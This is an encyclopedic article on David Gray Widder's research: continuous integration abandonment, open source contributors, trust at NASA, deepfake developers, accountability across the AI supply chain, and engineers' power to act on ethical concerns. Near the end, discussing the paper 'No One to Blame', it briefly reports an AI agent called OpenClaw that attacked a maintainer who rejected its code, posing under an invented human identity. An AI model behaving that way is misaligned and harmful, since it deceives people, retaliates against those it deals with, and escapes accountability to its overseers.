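# David Gray Widder: from software engineering research to the study of power in AI

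## Career, and early studies of how programmers work

David Gray Widder is an assistant professor in the School of Information at the University of Texas at Austin. He studies how the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems think about the harm those systems make possible, and who has the power to do anything about it. He trained in software engineering research, the study of how people build, test and maintain software and the tools they use. His earliest papers are about programmers and their tools, and have little to do with AI.

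Widder's work on AI is worth reading in good part because he bases his arguments about corporate power on interviews with engineers and on his time inside NASA, Microsoft and Intel. He said in the UT Austin School of Information's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025) that even engineers who develop ethical concerns "rarely have power to address these concerns". He concluded that most research on fairer AI will achieve little unless workers gain the means to use it or regulation restrains the largest companies. His papers have appeared in *Nature* and at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and his work has also reached *Wired* and the *New York Times*.

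### Posts and collaborators

Widder earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Oregon and then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's School of Computer Science. His staff page at the UT Austin School of Information, *David Widder*, also lists research at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Microsoft Research and Intel Labs, all done while he was a doctoral student. At Intel he worked with the researcher Dawn Nafus on interviews with AI developers. Less is public about his time at Microsoft. The author's note to *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, his article for the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, describes his work at all three places only as studying the challenges engineers face over trust and ethics in AI.

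From 2023 to 2025 he was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative. According to Tech Policy Press' *David Gray Widder*, he was also an affiliate of the research institute Data & Society and a research fellow of the European AI & Society Fund during that period. He started at Texas in December 2025, having already begun an analysis of US military calls for AI research proposals. His staff page there lists a forthcoming chapter on interdisciplinary work, written with Lucy Suchman and Sireesh Gururaja.

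His dissertation is titled "Ethics down the AI supply chain: playing with power". The supply chain is the sequence of people and organisations whose data, code and models end up in a finished AI product. According to the UT Austin School of Information, his findings are based on over 110 interviews with software engineers, plus his fieldwork at NASA, Microsoft and Intel. Researchers in this field mostly use semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of topics but lets the questions change with the answers. This method is good for finding reasons nobody had thought to ask about, but it doesn't reliably show how common each reason is. That is still true with 110 interviews, because the total presumably covers several projects with different questions and participants, so it isn't the sample size for any one claim.

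Most of his early work was collaborative, and the publication list in dblp's *David Gray Widder*, an entry in an index of computer science papers, shows who worked on what at Carnegie Mellon:

- Christian Kästner and Bogdan Vasilescu wrote three papers with him on open source projects, two about a testing service and one about contributors who quit.
- Claire Le Goues worked with him on a study of debugging and later, in 2024, on an essay about subjectivity and power in deciding what counts as a "bug".
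- Laura Dabbish and James Herbsleb joined him for the NASA study in 2021. They stayed for papers on gender in open source, deepfakes, engineers' ethical concerns, and how teams discuss AI ethics.

The same list includes a short paper of Widder's own on gender in open source communities, which he published in 2019 during the work on testing services. This suggests that his move from tools to politics was not sudden.

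### Why projects left Travis CI

Much of this early research drew on open source software, whose licence lets anyone read, change and reuse the code for any purpose. The lack of restrictions on use became important to Widder later, when he asked what developers can do about harmful uses. Open source software is practical to study because GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, keeps a public record of who changed what and when across a huge number of projects.

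Continuous integration is a routine for catching mistakes early when several programmers work on the same code, since their changes can clash or break something that used to work. They merge small changes often, and each time a server automatically rebuilds the program, runs its tests and reports whether they passed. Travis CI offered this as a cloud service, which a project could use by switching it on and adding a file of instructions to its code. It dominated the market among GitHub projects for a time, which makes it interesting that some left.

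In *I'm leaving you, Travis*, Widder, Hilton and colleagues (2018) looked for patterns in which software projects stopped using Travis CI, a testing service. Chuniversiteit's blog summary of the paper describes the sample. The researchers started with 38,214 public projects that had disabled the service, then removed those in niche programming languages and those where development stopped soon afterwards, since an inactive project doesn't need a testing service. They matched each of the remaining 1,819 with three similar projects that still used Travis CI.

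They then used logistic regression, a standard way of relating a yes-or-no outcome to several factors at once. It models the logarithm of the odds of leaving as a weighted sum of a project's features, such as its age, number of contributors and build length. Each weight converts into an odds ratio, where 2 means that projects with the feature had twice the odds of leaving of projects that were alike in every other measured respect.

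Projects with more complex builds were less likely to leave Travis, and larger projects were more likely to. The main programming language also mattered. The researchers were surprised that neither the number of attempts to configure Travis nor the spread of knowledge about it within the team had any effect on the rate of leaving. One might have expected teams that repeatedly changed their settings to be more likely to leave.

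Activity records can show who left but not much about why, so the follow-up study asked them. In *A Conceptual Replication of Continuous Integration Pain Points*, Widder, Hilton and colleagues (2019) drew 32 complaints about continuous integration from 37 earlier papers, then tested them on a new population. Earlier studies had mostly asked current users what annoyed them, but this one asked people who had left, on the theory that a problem serious enough to make someone leave is more than an annoyance.

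The researchers picked 400 projects at random from those that had turned Travis off and emailed whoever had most recently edited the instruction file. The survey's one question asked why the project had stopped using Travis and what had happened since. They got 132 answers, a response rate of 33%, compared with the 25% they had expected. Of these respondents, 78 had given up continuous integration altogether and 54 had moved to another service. The researchers also held 12 semi-structured interviews, choosing people who had given different reasons. Separately, they ran regressions on 6,239 projects, of which 1,087 had abandoned continuous integration, 352 had switched services, and 4,800 still used Travis.

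The most common complaint, from 28 respondents, was that Travis did not support a technology they needed. This was often Microsoft's Windows tools or Docker, a system for packaging a program with everything it needs to run. Another 20 blamed slow builds or limits on memory, disk space and build time. Seventeen wanted to use the same service across all their projects, a reason that none of the 37 earlier papers had mentioned. Fourteen said they had too few tests for the service to be useful, including one who had adopted Travis partly to force himself to write tests and said this hadn't worked so far.

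The regressions backed up several of these reasons. Projects in a language that Travis supported had roughly half the odds of leaving. Projects with more tests were less likely to abandon the practice, though no more or less likely to switch service, which makes sense because a new service does not supply the missing tests. The wish for consistency showed up as well. If a project's contributors had also worked on some other project that left Travis, its odds of switching were 83% higher and its odds of abandoning 49% higher. (The authors' own prose gives these as increases of 183% and 149%, which misreads the odds ratios of 1.83 and 1.49. The same slip affects several other percentages in the paper.)

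Among projects new to Travis, those that needed Docker had nine or ten times higher odds of switching. This is one of the most striking estimates, but also one of the least certain. Only 2% of the projects in the dataset needed Docker, and the standard error is compatible with anything from about a doubling of the odds to an increase by a factor of more than forty. The direction of the effect is believable, especially since the survey results are consistent with it, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

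Other results from the survey and the regression conflicted. Respondents said they had left because their project was barely active, yet in the regression inactive projects were much less likely to leave. Eight respondents named security or closed source code as a reason, yet projects with contributors from companies were less likely to abandon the practice. The results on build time were mixed. Projects with a longer last build were more likely to stay, but those with a history of exceptionally long builds were slightly more likely to leave.

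I don't think either method is simply wrong here.

A survey of people who left can collect their reasons, but it can't show how many projects with the same problem stayed. The authors suggest that most maintainers of an inactive project never bother to switch the service off, so the few who do will truthfully cite inactivity even though most inactive projects stay. The regression has a different weakness, because it relies on indirect measures. A long build, for example, may frustrate a team, or it may mean that the service is doing valuable work.

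Eleven complaints from the earlier literature, including the fear of losing face by breaking the build, did not come up in the survey. Widder and colleagues took these to be annoyances people tolerate. That is plausible for open source projects, the only kind they surveyed, but the fear of losing face could matter more on a company's internal code, where a manager may be watching.

### People who stop contributing, and people who debug

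Widder also worked with Kästner and Vasilescu on a study of why people, rather than projects, give things up. Its first author was Courtney Miller, then a student at New College of Florida, who did part of the work during a summer research programme at Carnegie Mellon.

 

In *Why do People Give Up FLOSSing?* (2019), Miller, Widder and colleagues studied established contributors to free and open source software (FLOSS). They searched GitHub records for people who had made at least 100 code changes in each of three successive six-month periods and then almost none in the next. They emailed 702 of these contributors and got 151 usable answers.

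The most common reason for quitting, with 37 mentions, was a new job that did not support open source work, and reasons related to work or study were the largest group overall. Loss of interest and lack of support from peers, which earlier research had tended to stress, had 24 and 16 mentions. In a statistical model of 206 contributors, half of whom had quit, people who changed jobs or worked mainly in office hours were more likely to quit, while those who were more active or worked on more popular projects were less likely to. The sample is small, and the researchers warn against drawing statistical conclusions from their comparisons between groups of respondents. Still, the study suggests that much of what happens to open source projects depends on decisions made by employers, who may have no connection with the project.

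The debugging study, which Zack Coker led and Le Goues co-wrote, also came out in 2019. It examined how programmers find faults in applications built on a framework, a body of ready-made code that supplies the program's structure and calls the programmer's own code when needed. A fault in such an application may come from misunderstanding code that somebody else wrote.

### Trust in an automatic coding tool at NASA

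Widder next observed engineers at work, in a study with Dabbish, Herbsleb, Alexandra Holloway and Scott Davidoff. *Trust in Collaborative Automation in High Stakes Software Engineering Work* (2021) examined a NASA team that was developing a tool to write software automatically and starting to use it for an upcoming space mission.

Widder described the setting in *Episode 4* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast Deep Dive AI. The tool was open source and took over some of the programmers' own work. He was, in his words, "a fly on the wall" while the team built it and began to rely on it. Observation can reveal things that an interview misses, because people do not always do what they say they do. He could also follow the tool's introduction as it happened instead of asking people to remember it.

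The question was whether engineers would trust the tool, which matters more at NASA than in most workplaces. Widder called the agency a high-reliability organisation, a research term for places where failure has extremely serious consequences. He contrasted the tool with Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which a programmer could try out on a few lines for fun, whereas code for a space mission has to work. The engineers also cared a great deal about the mission for its own sake and kept pictures of past missions on their walls. In the interview, Widder explained why trust mattered so much there, but not what earned or lost it.

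A single team at a space agency is an odd basis for generalising about programmers. Few companies risk losing a spacecraft if their code fails, and few have staff so devoted to the product. Widder also counted himself among the "space nerds", which probably helped him fit in and may have made him a more sympathetic observer than most.

Widder later drew lessons from the case more about the people around the tool than about the tool itself. By the time of the podcast, he had also studied developers of open source software for making deepfakes, videos that put one person's likeness onto another person's body. He said that everyone at NASA could agree on what a harm would be. If the spacecraft blew up or stopped working, that was bad for both the people who wrote the software and the people who used it. He allowed that a rival state might see things differently.

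The deepfake developers had no such agreement to rely on. Their community had firm rules against using the software to make pornography without the subject's consent, but many of the users were anonymous and belonged to no common organisation, and some of them wanted to make such pornography.

The podcast's host suggested instead that NASA controlled the tool and knew who its users were. Widder answered that people there had been "already on the same page." Both explanations fit the two cases. The NASA engineers shared an employer and a goal and could talk in person, while the deepfake developers had none of this with the people who downloaded their code. Separating agreement from control would require a case where developers know their users well and still disagree with them about what counts as harm.

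## Interviews with AI developers, with Dawn Nafus of Intel Labs

Dawn Nafus is an anthropologist at Intel. Intel describes her in a staff profile as a Principal Engineer at Intel Labs who works on responsible AI governance and sits on the company's advisory council on the subject. A separate Intel page, *Dawn Nafus*, lists her books on self-tracking and health sensors. She earned her doctorate in anthropology at the University of Cambridge in 2003, according to *Dawn Nafus*, her faculty page at PNCA, an art college in Oregon.

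Widder met Nafus during his internship at Intel, as he said in a 2023 podcast interview, This Anthro Life's *Developing Responsible AI with David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus*. He had noticed that research on responsible AI made assumptions about what developers see as their job and what power they have to act on it, and he wanted to find out what they actually thought. Nafus had a more practical reason. Around 2017 and 2018, after a study called Gender Shades found racial and gender disparities in commercial face-analysis software, her lab director began asking what Intel needed to do. Intel releases some AI models and has many customers who use AI, but it builds few of the products that make the news. Working out where its responsibilities begin and end became part of Nafus's job.

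Nafus brought ideas from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how social relations shape science and technology and are shaped by them. Ethics guidelines often say what "developers should" do, and Nafus asked which developers they meant. A checklist of possible harms presupposes that someone can see the whole system and change it. Lucy Suchman, whose work Widder and Nafus drew on most, argued that nobody has such a view. In her account of located accountability, developers answer for technology from their own position, through the people they work with, supply and depend on. This gave Widder different questions to ask in interviews, such as whom developers think they are accountable to and whom they could reach if they tried.

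### The deepfake developers

In *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues asked how members of one deepfake project reasoned about the ethics of their work. They interviewed eleven people, all men and mostly from the United States and Europe, who wrote or tested the code, moderated the forums or used the software. They chose the project because it was an extreme case and because its leaders had taken an unusually public ethical stand. Anyone who even discussed pornography on the project's chat server faced an immediate ban. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

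The developers thought they could do little about misuse, for several reasons. One was the project's licence, the GNU General Public License, which, like other open source licences, allowed any use. The free software movement calls this principle Freedom 0. A leader of the project concluded that "we can't do anything about that", though he had helped to choose the licence. By then it was practically impossible to change, because many anonymous past contributors would have had to consent.

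The licence also affected participants' views of technical safeguards. The leaders had discussed a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify each video as fake, but many participants saw no point in these because anyone could delete them from the public code.

Others thought that deepfakes would keep improving no matter what they did. The original face-swapping algorithm was already circulating widely and rival projects existed, so they believed closing this one would change nothing. Some also considered the software a neutral tool and compared it to Photoshop or to paint, since nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive picture.

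In his Open Source Initiative interview, Widder replied that a barrier can be worth having even if some people get past it. He compared a built-in restriction to a speed bump. Many people who want to make pornography can't program, so a filter would stop them even though a programmer could remove it. He said that stopping even 10% of harmful uses would matter a great deal to the women affected. He answered the argument that the technology's progress is inevitable by saying that it might improve without any one volunteer, but probably more slowly. One of the eleven participants had made much the same case for filters.

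The 10% is only illustrative, and one leader raised an objection that the speed bump doesn't fully address. He expected that if he added filters, somebody would "fork" the project (copy the code and develop it separately without them), and users would move to the fork, which would have no ethical rules or moderators. A filter may well stop most users individually, but one skilled programmer can remove it for all of them. How much harm this does depends on whether the fork is easy to find and whether anyone maintains it, which can't be determined from the interviews. Widder and colleagues suggest technical restrictions only as a topic for further study.

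Instead, the leaders refused technical help to people making pornography and banned them. This had some effect because the software was hard to use. But they didn't use all the control they had. One leader said crash reports sometimes revealed pornographic uses, but he tried not to read those details because he wanted the reports for fixing bugs. He conceded that one could argue he should ban those users as soon as he saw them.

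### Harm from building and harm from use

Widder and colleagues used the case to propose a continuum of harms, from those caused by implementation to those caused by use. Developers can fix implementation harms by changing the code or data without changing the software's purpose. Widder's example in the podcast was software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and is biased by its training data. Harms from use include deepfake pornography. The software works as intended, so there is no bug to fix, and making its output more realistic probably makes the harm worse.

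Open source helps much more with problems in how software is implemented than with problems in how it is used. When code is public, outsiders can inspect it and find faults. One participant recalled a closed-source deepfake app whose author had hidden a program in it that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. That program would have been harder to hide in public code. But publishing the code doesn't reveal who runs it or why, and it saves a malicious user the work of writing it.

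It is a continuum because design affects use. A tool that takes an hour to learn will attract different users from one that takes a month. The prediction software isn't purely a case of bad implementation either, since a court could use even an unbiased prediction in a way many people would object to.

The distinction matters because many ethics checklists focus on implementation and rely on the assumption that whoever makes the software knows or controls what happens to it afterwards. That is sometimes true. Google knew its customer when it supplied the US military with AI for analysing drone footage, and it could decline to renew the contract. The deepfake developers had no such contract or known customer.

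### Dislocated accountabilities

Most commercial AI falls between these cases, with known customers at some points and strangers at others. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI about how far they thought their responsibility extended. The participants included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open source projects. The journal *Big Data & Society* published the paper in 2023.

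Widder and Nafus focus mainly on modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that a developer can work on one without knowing the details of the others. Programmers have relied on it since the 1970s, and large systems would be very hard to build without it. They argue that developers who are used to not needing to know how other components work come to feel that they also don't need to know how other people use the components they build.

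Widder and Nafus illustrate the AI supply chain with a camera system that detects people at the perimeter of a power plant. The system is hypothetical, but they interviewed developers in comparable positions on other products.

The system might begin as academic research, where a researcher knows the method thoroughly and controls its design but has no particular use in mind. One academic in the study had developed a general procedure for optimising machine learning models and liked that its applications were potentially endless. When the interviewer asked about worrying uses, he could think only of ways people might abuse any machine learning. Widder and Nafus object that a better optimiser also makes a harmful system work better. Another participant compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels.

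Somebody then turns the research into a pretrained model and puts it in an open source library. This developer knows how fast and accurate the model is and decides which components go into it. The nearest match in the interviews was an engineer who built machine translation demonstrations from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, because it was someone else's project. He also didn't think it was his job to fix biased translations, because he thought the next engineer would know about bias and the client who deployed the service bore the final responsibility. In the camera example, a developer who reasoned this way could pass on a detector that misses some people more often than others, assuming that somebody later will check.

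Next, a systems integrator trains the model further at the plant and makes it work with the existing hardware. Integrators know the customer and the site, and can refuse the job. The interviewee in a comparable role was a technical lead whose company sold virtual reality services to defence clients. He said the company vetted its customers, and he was uneasy about relying on Facebook's headset platform. But he was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the users, and he wanted fewer conversations with customers. The plant's staff might adapt the system again, but Widder and Nafus present no interviewee comparable to them or to the people the camera watches.

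Participants believed that developers gain control as the range of possible uses narrows. That sounds right, but someone near the end of the chain won't necessarily accept the responsibility. The technical lead was as close to the use as any of these three, and he still preferred to leave the social side to colleagues. Growth can make this worse. One participant who did user research for a machine learning framework knew his current clients and was confident that none did harm, but he expected to lose track once the company had 10,000 of them.

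The interviews also include people who did take responsibility, usually for reasons outside the formal process. Some worried about their reputation, and one found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his work helped drones to kill people. Another case involved a computer vision team whose prospective client wanted to track garment workers. One developer watched the client's videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would report them as idle whenever they rested. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away. This probably spared those workers some surveillance, at least from this supplier, but nobody had to tell the client or the employer why the project had stalled.

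### Three remedies

Widder and Nafus offer three ways forward, depending on how far the reader is willing to give up modularity.

The easiest option is to act within the modules, because this leaves the division of labour alone. A company could define exactly which ethical tasks belong to developers and which to sales, legal or user research staff. Developers could also add what they know to a model card, a short document on a model's purpose, test results and failings, which would travel with the model from company to company. But because the division of labour stays the same, people outside the chain get no say, and regulators and journalists are left to deal with any harm that is outside everyone's job description.

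One approach is to strengthen the links between suppliers and customers. Customers could ask suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and whether the workers who labelled it earned a decent wage. Contracts and licences could discourage harmful uses. One team in the study had already done something similar with its software, by removing tools that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into face recognition, which identifies whose they are. Users could still train a recognition model themselves, but it took more work. The drawback of this approach is that some harmful use continues, and nothing guarantees a hearing for the people it affects. Some companies also have reasons to keep quiet about their ethics work. Widder and Nafus cite research on start-ups that hid theirs from investors to avoid admitting limitations.

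Developers could reject modularity and build each system with the people who will live with it. For example, the researcher Mary Gray worked with community health workers in North Carolina to produce a patient intake form, which took 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of less frequent ones. The result is more likely to suit the people it is for, but the process is slow and investors may dislike it. It is also unclear what such a team should do about compilers and other general tools that it can't realistically rebuild.

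Readers disagreed about what the paper recommended. Nafus told This Anthro Life that computer scientists thought rejecting modularity was impossible, while STS reviewers thought rejecting it was the whole point. Some of Widder's colleagues asked whether they could turn ethics into a module too. The interviews are good evidence of a problem, but they offer little evidence about which remedy works, since the study tested none.

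### How far to trust the interviews

Both samples are small, and 37 of the 38 interviews were with men. This matters particularly for the deepfake study, which has no woman's account of what the developers could have done, although the victims of deepfakes are overwhelmingly women. The garment case came from the only woman in the supply chain study. One case proves little, but it gives reason to wonder what a more balanced sample would have found.

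Widder and Nafus found participants through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from earlier participants. People found through contacts and referrals tend to resemble each other. Those who agree to an hour-long interview about responsible AI may also care about it more than most developers do, so the study could understate how readily developers disown responsibility for harm.

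Self-reports are good evidence of what developers believe about their responsibilities but weaker evidence of what they do. Widder and colleagues acknowledge this in the deepfake paper, though there they also observed the project's chat and its work on GitHub. In the study with Nafus, the developers matched to the camera's stages worked on unrelated products, so nobody traced a particular harm from one company to the next.

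Intel employed Nafus and partly funded the deepfake study, but the main finding doesn't look like a favour to the company. The papers argue that makers of general-purpose components share responsibility for what others do with them, whereas a company that supplies parts might prefer to leave that responsibility with its customers. It is easier to suspect Intel's influence on the choice of remedies. Nafus herself joked that STS reviewers saw the option of keeping modularity as a concession to her industry background. The preprint doesn't name the eight companies, so readers can't tell whether Intel staff were among the participants.

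*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a later review of 161 empirical studies, is consistent with the interviews. It found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI and that the work had become more routine, but that they often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well.

### What became of the supply chain idea

Widder's follow-up papers extended the supply chain analysis in both directions. Most AI ethics work focuses downstream, on what users might do. In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) argued for also examining where a system's parts come from. They compared Nike, which at first disclaimed responsibility for working conditions in its suppliers' factories, with OpenAI, which pointed to a subcontractor when critics objected that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT.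 Laws already address such problems in physical supply chains. The United States, for example, bans goods made even partly in Xinjiang unless the importer can show that no forced labour went into them. Widder and Wong also suggest that governments use their own purchasing to demand better answers from suppliers. Their short position paper offers analogies and proposals but does not test them.

In *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, first posted in 2023, Attard-Frost and Widder (2024) thought the word "supply" was too narrow. A supply chain describes goods moving one way, towards a consumer. A value chain, as they define it, also includes the money and knowledge that move back up the chain, and the energy, water, minerals and labour that AI requires. They reviewed 67 sources, chosen to illustrate this range of concerns, so the review can't show how common each concern is. The wider view covers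 things that European and Canadian rules omitted at the time, such as hardware production. It also makes it harder to say who is responsible for what, and to whom, which was the problem Widder and Nafus started with.

Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) have since revised the idea more sharply. In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, they say that AI supply chains lack the modularity that would help people isolate and correct failures. This and Widder and Nafus's finding of too much modularity can both be true, because companies can divide up the work neatly while a flaw in the training data still spreads through every product built on the model. Hopkins and colleagues also stress that the remedy an injured person can get depends on each company's market power, which developers' beliefs about their jobs don't determine.

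The AI supply chain has also turned out to be less linear than its name suggests. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used automated searches and a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, and found a network of about 9,700 organisations. Some links form loops, as when one company invests in a second, which invests in a third, which invests in the first. No company in such a loop is clearly upstream of the others. The map is densest around the 36 model providers from which the search began, and it leaves out private deals. Because it maps organisations, it can show that two companies are connected but not whether an engineer at either one feels responsible for the other's product.

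Lawyers face the same problem of dividing responsibility. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the providers of general-purpose models, the providers of AI systems and the organisations that deploy them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that model providers generally have more expertise and resources, while system providers and deployers know more about how people will use the system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, which is close to a legal version of located accountability. It also suggests that suppliers probably keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, a less innocent cause of ignorance than the habits of modular programming.

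Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *No One to Blame*, they argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible until the arrangement changes. They drew up a list of 20 warning signs from earlier literature and 27 expert interviews. When they applied it to OpenClaw, an open source AI agent that carries out long tasks with little supervision, they found 17 of the 20. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked the maintainer of an open source project who had rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Better model cards or tougher questions for suppliers would have done little for the maintainer, who had no supplier to ask.

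## Survey and interview evidence on who can act on ethical concerns

Many of the developers Widder and Nafus interviewed thought that preventing harm was somebody else's job. Ethics courses, checklists and company principles are roughly meant to address this by teaching developers to notice harms and feel responsible for them. For his next study, Widder asked people who had already noticed harms what happened when they tried to act, and concluded that the main thing they lacked was power.

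### What engineers objected to, and what they did

For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. They asked whether respondents had ever had ethical concerns about software they had to work on, what they did about them and how it ended. They did not define ethics, because they thought a list of principles such as fairness would draw attention to faults in a system's design and away from objections to its purpose.

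Respondents had written code for a median of 15 years. They lived on six continents (the abstract gives five), though 102 of the 115 were in North America or Europe. Only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time. Most interviewees were contractors or wrote software for business customers or for firms outside the technology industry.

The most common worry was military use, with 17 mentions, five of them about navigation software for autonomous drones. Privacy had 14 mentions, advertising 13 and surveillance 11. A few people mentioned the environment, lost jobs or inequality. Many of these concerns would be the same whether or not the software used AI, so the researchers argued for studying the ethics of technology more broadly.

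They also sorted the concerns by how much of the employer's business each one called into question. The narrowest were about a bug, and wider ones about a feature, a whole product or the organisation's reason for existing. Employers usually want bugs fixed, so concerns about bugs were the easiest to raise. At the other extreme, an engineer at a payday lender objected to the lending itself. He said this was "not really a concern you can raise", since it would have meant asking the founders to close the company.

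Some people got their way by finding a reason their managers cared about. One researcher was uneasy about facial identification, which works out who is in a picture. He pointed out that his team had too few people for identification, the harder task, and so steered the project towards verification, which only checks whether two pictures show the same person. An interviewee who worked on hospital software refused to help with a rushed update and dared the manager to fire them, and management reconsidered. Others resisted quietly. One respondent, whose employer wanted a way around spam filters, deliberately built one that worked badly.

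Quitting or refusing work had mixed results. One contractor heard that the client had cancelled the project after he left. Another respondent turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and wished he had taken the work and done it badly.

Widder and colleagues don't report how often these efforts worked, and a figure from this sample wouldn't mean much. The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through channels devoted to software ethics. People who reported a problem and saw it fixed quickly may not remember it as an ethical concern, so the sample could overrepresent disputes that went badly.

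### The flood insurance case

One interviewee was a software consultant whose client wanted a feature that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they were eligible for insurance. He realised that a rounding error near a boundary could wrongly deny someone cover. He took this seriously partly because he had lost belongings in a flood.

As a simple fix, he proposed that the software return a third answer besides yes and no, meaning that somebody should check further. The client cut him off, said she didn't care and told him to do the work. His manager then reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him. He quit, helped by his parents' promise to keep him from becoming homeless.

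He described raising the concern with the client as one of the most terrifying moments of his life. Afterwards he suffered from anxiety and depression, and he tried not to get too involved in new jobs so that leaving would be easier. He quit several jobs over ethical concerns, and was once so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work.

The same man got a very different response when he reported a problem in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several well-known crane accidents, and everyone was anxious about getting the simulations right. His colleagues investigated and found a data entry error. He had spotted a problem and spoken up both times, but the people in charge shared his goal from the start only in the crane case. The two cases are about as close as the study comes to a controlled comparison, but they rest on one man's memory, and nobody interviewed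 the insurance client, who may have had reasons he never heard.

### What held people back

Money was the most obvious constraint. Respondents with savings and no dependants found it easier to refuse, and one interviewee could afford to act because of a life insurance payment after a father's death. Immigration status mattered too. One interviewee said that Indian workers on US H-1B visas who lose a job must quickly find another or leave the country, so they take whatever is available. A director told another interviewee, who worked in humanitarian aid, that the sector was small and that the interviewee's career in it was more or less over.

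Both hostile and friendly managers discouraged people from speaking up, the friendly ones because nobody wanted to upset them. One man found it easier to object while working remotely because he cared less what his manager thought. Non-profit organisations faced a pressure similar to the profit motive. One interviewee believed that the donors to an aid project mainly wanted to keep refugees out of Europe.

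Widder and colleagues recommend helping engineers build collective power, for example through unions, but they have much better evidence for the problem than for this remedy. Hardly anyone in the study mentioned unions, and the one interviewee who had tried to organise colleagues did so alone. Groups plausibly have leverage that individuals lack, as one interviewee said, but the study contains few attempts to test this.

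Another question is whether engineers should get their way. The researchers accepted participants' own judgments of what was unethical. That seems fine for flood insurance, but many people think building weapons for their country is right. Giving engineers more power would also give them more power to block work the public supports.

### How typical these engineers are

Larger surveys have produced mixed results. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through a paid survey platform. About 57% said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Of the 116 in this group who answered a question about telling senior colleagues about such issues, only 27% said that doing so rarely or never influenced the product, which is a considerably more optimistic finding than those from Widder's interviews.

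Olson and colleagues call Widder's respondents "ethics advocates", in contrast to their own. That overstates the difference somewhat, since his survey was open to anyone who had ever had a concern, but his sample probably does overrepresent people who care a lot. The two surveys also covered different problems. Olson and colleagues included poor accessibility and unclear documentation of data use, and Widder's results imply that employers will fix narrow faults more readily than abandon a product. Olson and colleagues also found that people who spoke up more often reported more influence (a rank correlation of 0.585). This may be because persistence works or because people who get nowhere stop speaking up.

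*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, preprint October 2025, published online January 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 421 developers in Silicon Valley. Its best-known result is that 74% said they would build a feature that restricted people's freedoms, such as a tool for surveilling citizens, if they felt pressure to. IT Brew, a trade news site, described this as most engineers confessing that they would turn a blind eye.

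But the question was hypothetical, so it measured what developers expect they would do. One answer option was to do it "without significant objection", which suggests that the 74% includes people who would object first. More than half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 81% thought the chief executive's beliefs had at least a fair amount of influence on the company's products. These answers fit Widder's view that awareness isn't the main thing missing. But they don't show whether developers lack the power or the will to refuse, because a developer who complies may be afraid of losing the job or may not mind enough. Miklian and Hoelscher caution that their sample was not random.

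Choosing a first job might be a better test of willingness, since no boss can yet threaten to fire the applicant. *It's about power* called for research on how job seekers weigh ethics, and Widder later joined such a study, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents first reported which companies they had applied to, then how they felt about issues such as military work and privacy. If someone's answers conflicted, for example if they strongly opposed military work but had applied to Amazon, the researchers asked them to explain.

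Most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. Common justifications were the need for money and the belief that unethical employers were impossible to avoid. One respondent said they "will take an internship from Satan if it means I don't go homeless". So financial insecurity limits people's choices before they have an employer, though some of these students presumably had other options and preferred the salary. The test is also rather crude, since someone can work at Amazon without working on a military contract. Abdalla and colleagues describe their sample as too small to represent computer science students generally.

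### Talking about ethics at work and in a game

Engineers also raise concerns in meetings, where colleagues affect what they feel able to say. In *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) studied 16 people in four teams. Two teams came from a US technology multinational, one came from a European media streaming company, and the fourth was an activist collective concerned with carceral technology (technology for policing, prisons and detention).

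The researchers were interested in "license to critique", a term from work on corporate sustainability standards. A team has license to critique if its members feel free to raise concerns that a standard doesn't list. When a standard lists the concerns that matter, people may start to treat other concerns as off limits.

Companies were reluctant to let researchers watch real ethics discussions, so each team played a card game for an hour and a half. In the game, called What Could Go Wrong?, one card names an automated technology, such as autonomous food delivery. Players add cards for a type of user, such as a blind user, or an event, such as a plague of locusts, and discuss what might happen. The researchers then interviewed all but one of the players about how the game differed from their usual conversations.

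Participants said that "scope" usually limited discussion of ethical concerns at work. Calling a concern out of scope dismisses it gently, because nobody has to argue that it is wrong. One participant recalled a colleague who raised the climate impact of large language models to no effect, because the team had been told to use them. Another had heard that she was "too negative at work" and had begun saving her disagreements for the issues she felt most strongly about. Some people were more careful around managers, though members of the one team that played the game with its manager said they spoke freely.

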